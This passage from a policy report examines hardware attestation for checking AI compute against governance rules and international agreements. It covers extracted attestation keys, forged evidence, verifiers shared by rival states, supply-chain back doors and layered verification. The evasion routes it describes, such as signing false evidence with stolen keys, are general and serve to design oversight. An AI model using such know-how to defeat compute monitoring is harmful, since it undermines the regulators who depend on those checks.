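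### Physical access

Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from server processors. Intel and AMD have said that their protected virtual machines are not designed to resist such attacks.

That position suits a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's physical security, but a regulator is checking the operator, who controls that security. Someone with a stolen key could sign false evidence that the verifier couldn't distinguish from genuine evidence. A registry that ties each key to one machine would limit the thief to impersonating that machine.

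Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, much as IAEA safeguards do, because no device can rule out tampering completely. Seals and cameras around existing servers could do this, but they would bring back some of the cost of site visits, which remote attestation was supposed to reduce.

### Verifiers for rival states

Suppose the US and China agreed to check each other's AI servers. If both used NVIDIA GPUs, Chinese inspectors would depend on an American company for the GPUs' keys, firmware and reference values. They couldn't rule out that NVIDIA had signed special firmware for the US government. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese-made chips.

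Each state could run its own verifier on the same evidence. If both contributed a random number to the nonce, neither would have to rely on the other to know that the evidence was fresh. They could trace any disagreement to a particular reference value or policy rule. But Sun and colleagues warn that a machine's certificates let others track it, that component labels expose its layout, and that measurements can reveal firmware versions. A rival's intelligence agency could use this evidence to find servers with unpatched flaws.

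A jointly controlled verifier could keep the evidence inside and release only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" for re-running AI workloads, and it might also work as this kind of verifier. The inspecting state supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected state supervises their use and limits what information leaves.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a shared data centre is hard to build because both states would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, from chip designers to memory makers, had put a back door in the chips. Open-source processors offer some precedent but are far slower than leading AI chips. Speed matters less for an attestation verifier, since an ordinary, slow processor can check signatures and compare hashes. But even if both sides trusted the verifier, the evidence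 it judged would still come from GPUs that one side did not trust.

Inspectors would need more than firmware hashes to trust the GPUs. Baker and colleagues think that untrusted suppliers might have to disclose their designs extensively and let inspectors scan chips to confirm that the chips match the designs. They list that comparison as an unsolved research problem. A GPU maker would have strong commercial reasons to refuse, and its government might not allow the disclosure. Some vendors already commission independent reviews, but the detailed findings are confidential, so the reviews wouldn't satisfy a rival state unless its own experts took part.

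A vendor might agree to open only the part that measures the firmware and signs the result. Ansari notes that some researchers recommend open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for chips that enforce AI rules. With an open root of trust and a way to check that the chip contains it, a rival could have more confidence that a reported hash is the true hash of the firmware, but still wouldn't know what the firmware does.

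### Is composite attestation a useful foundation?

The best argument for such a check is that several other measures depend on it. A timed reply shows where a chip is only if that chip sent it, and a workload certificate means little if unknown firmware could have written it. Much of the hardware is already in data centres, and a remote check costs far less than a visit. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a check can be worthwhile even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. In the Super Micro case, the replicas would have needed working chips, or a link to some, to pass.

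Critics can object that if the keys fail, the location checks and workload certificates fail with them. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they don't rule out that existing features are secure enough. The same chip both runs the workload and reports on it, so stronger security can mean lower performance or a later release. Manufacturers typically can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

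One proposal is to add layers of verification that fail for different reasons, such as network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. A regulator could start using some of the personnel-based measures now, but many of the technical ones still need years of work.

The weight a pass deserves depends on who might be cheating. A reseller who diverts a few hundred GPUs would probably find it hard to defeat attestation, random recalls and site visits together. A government with its own hardware laboratories and a whole training programme to hide might well extract keys, so its passes deserve little weight without other evidence. Its failures could still be useful, because a server that stops replying or shows unknown firmware gives inspectors a reason to visit that building first.
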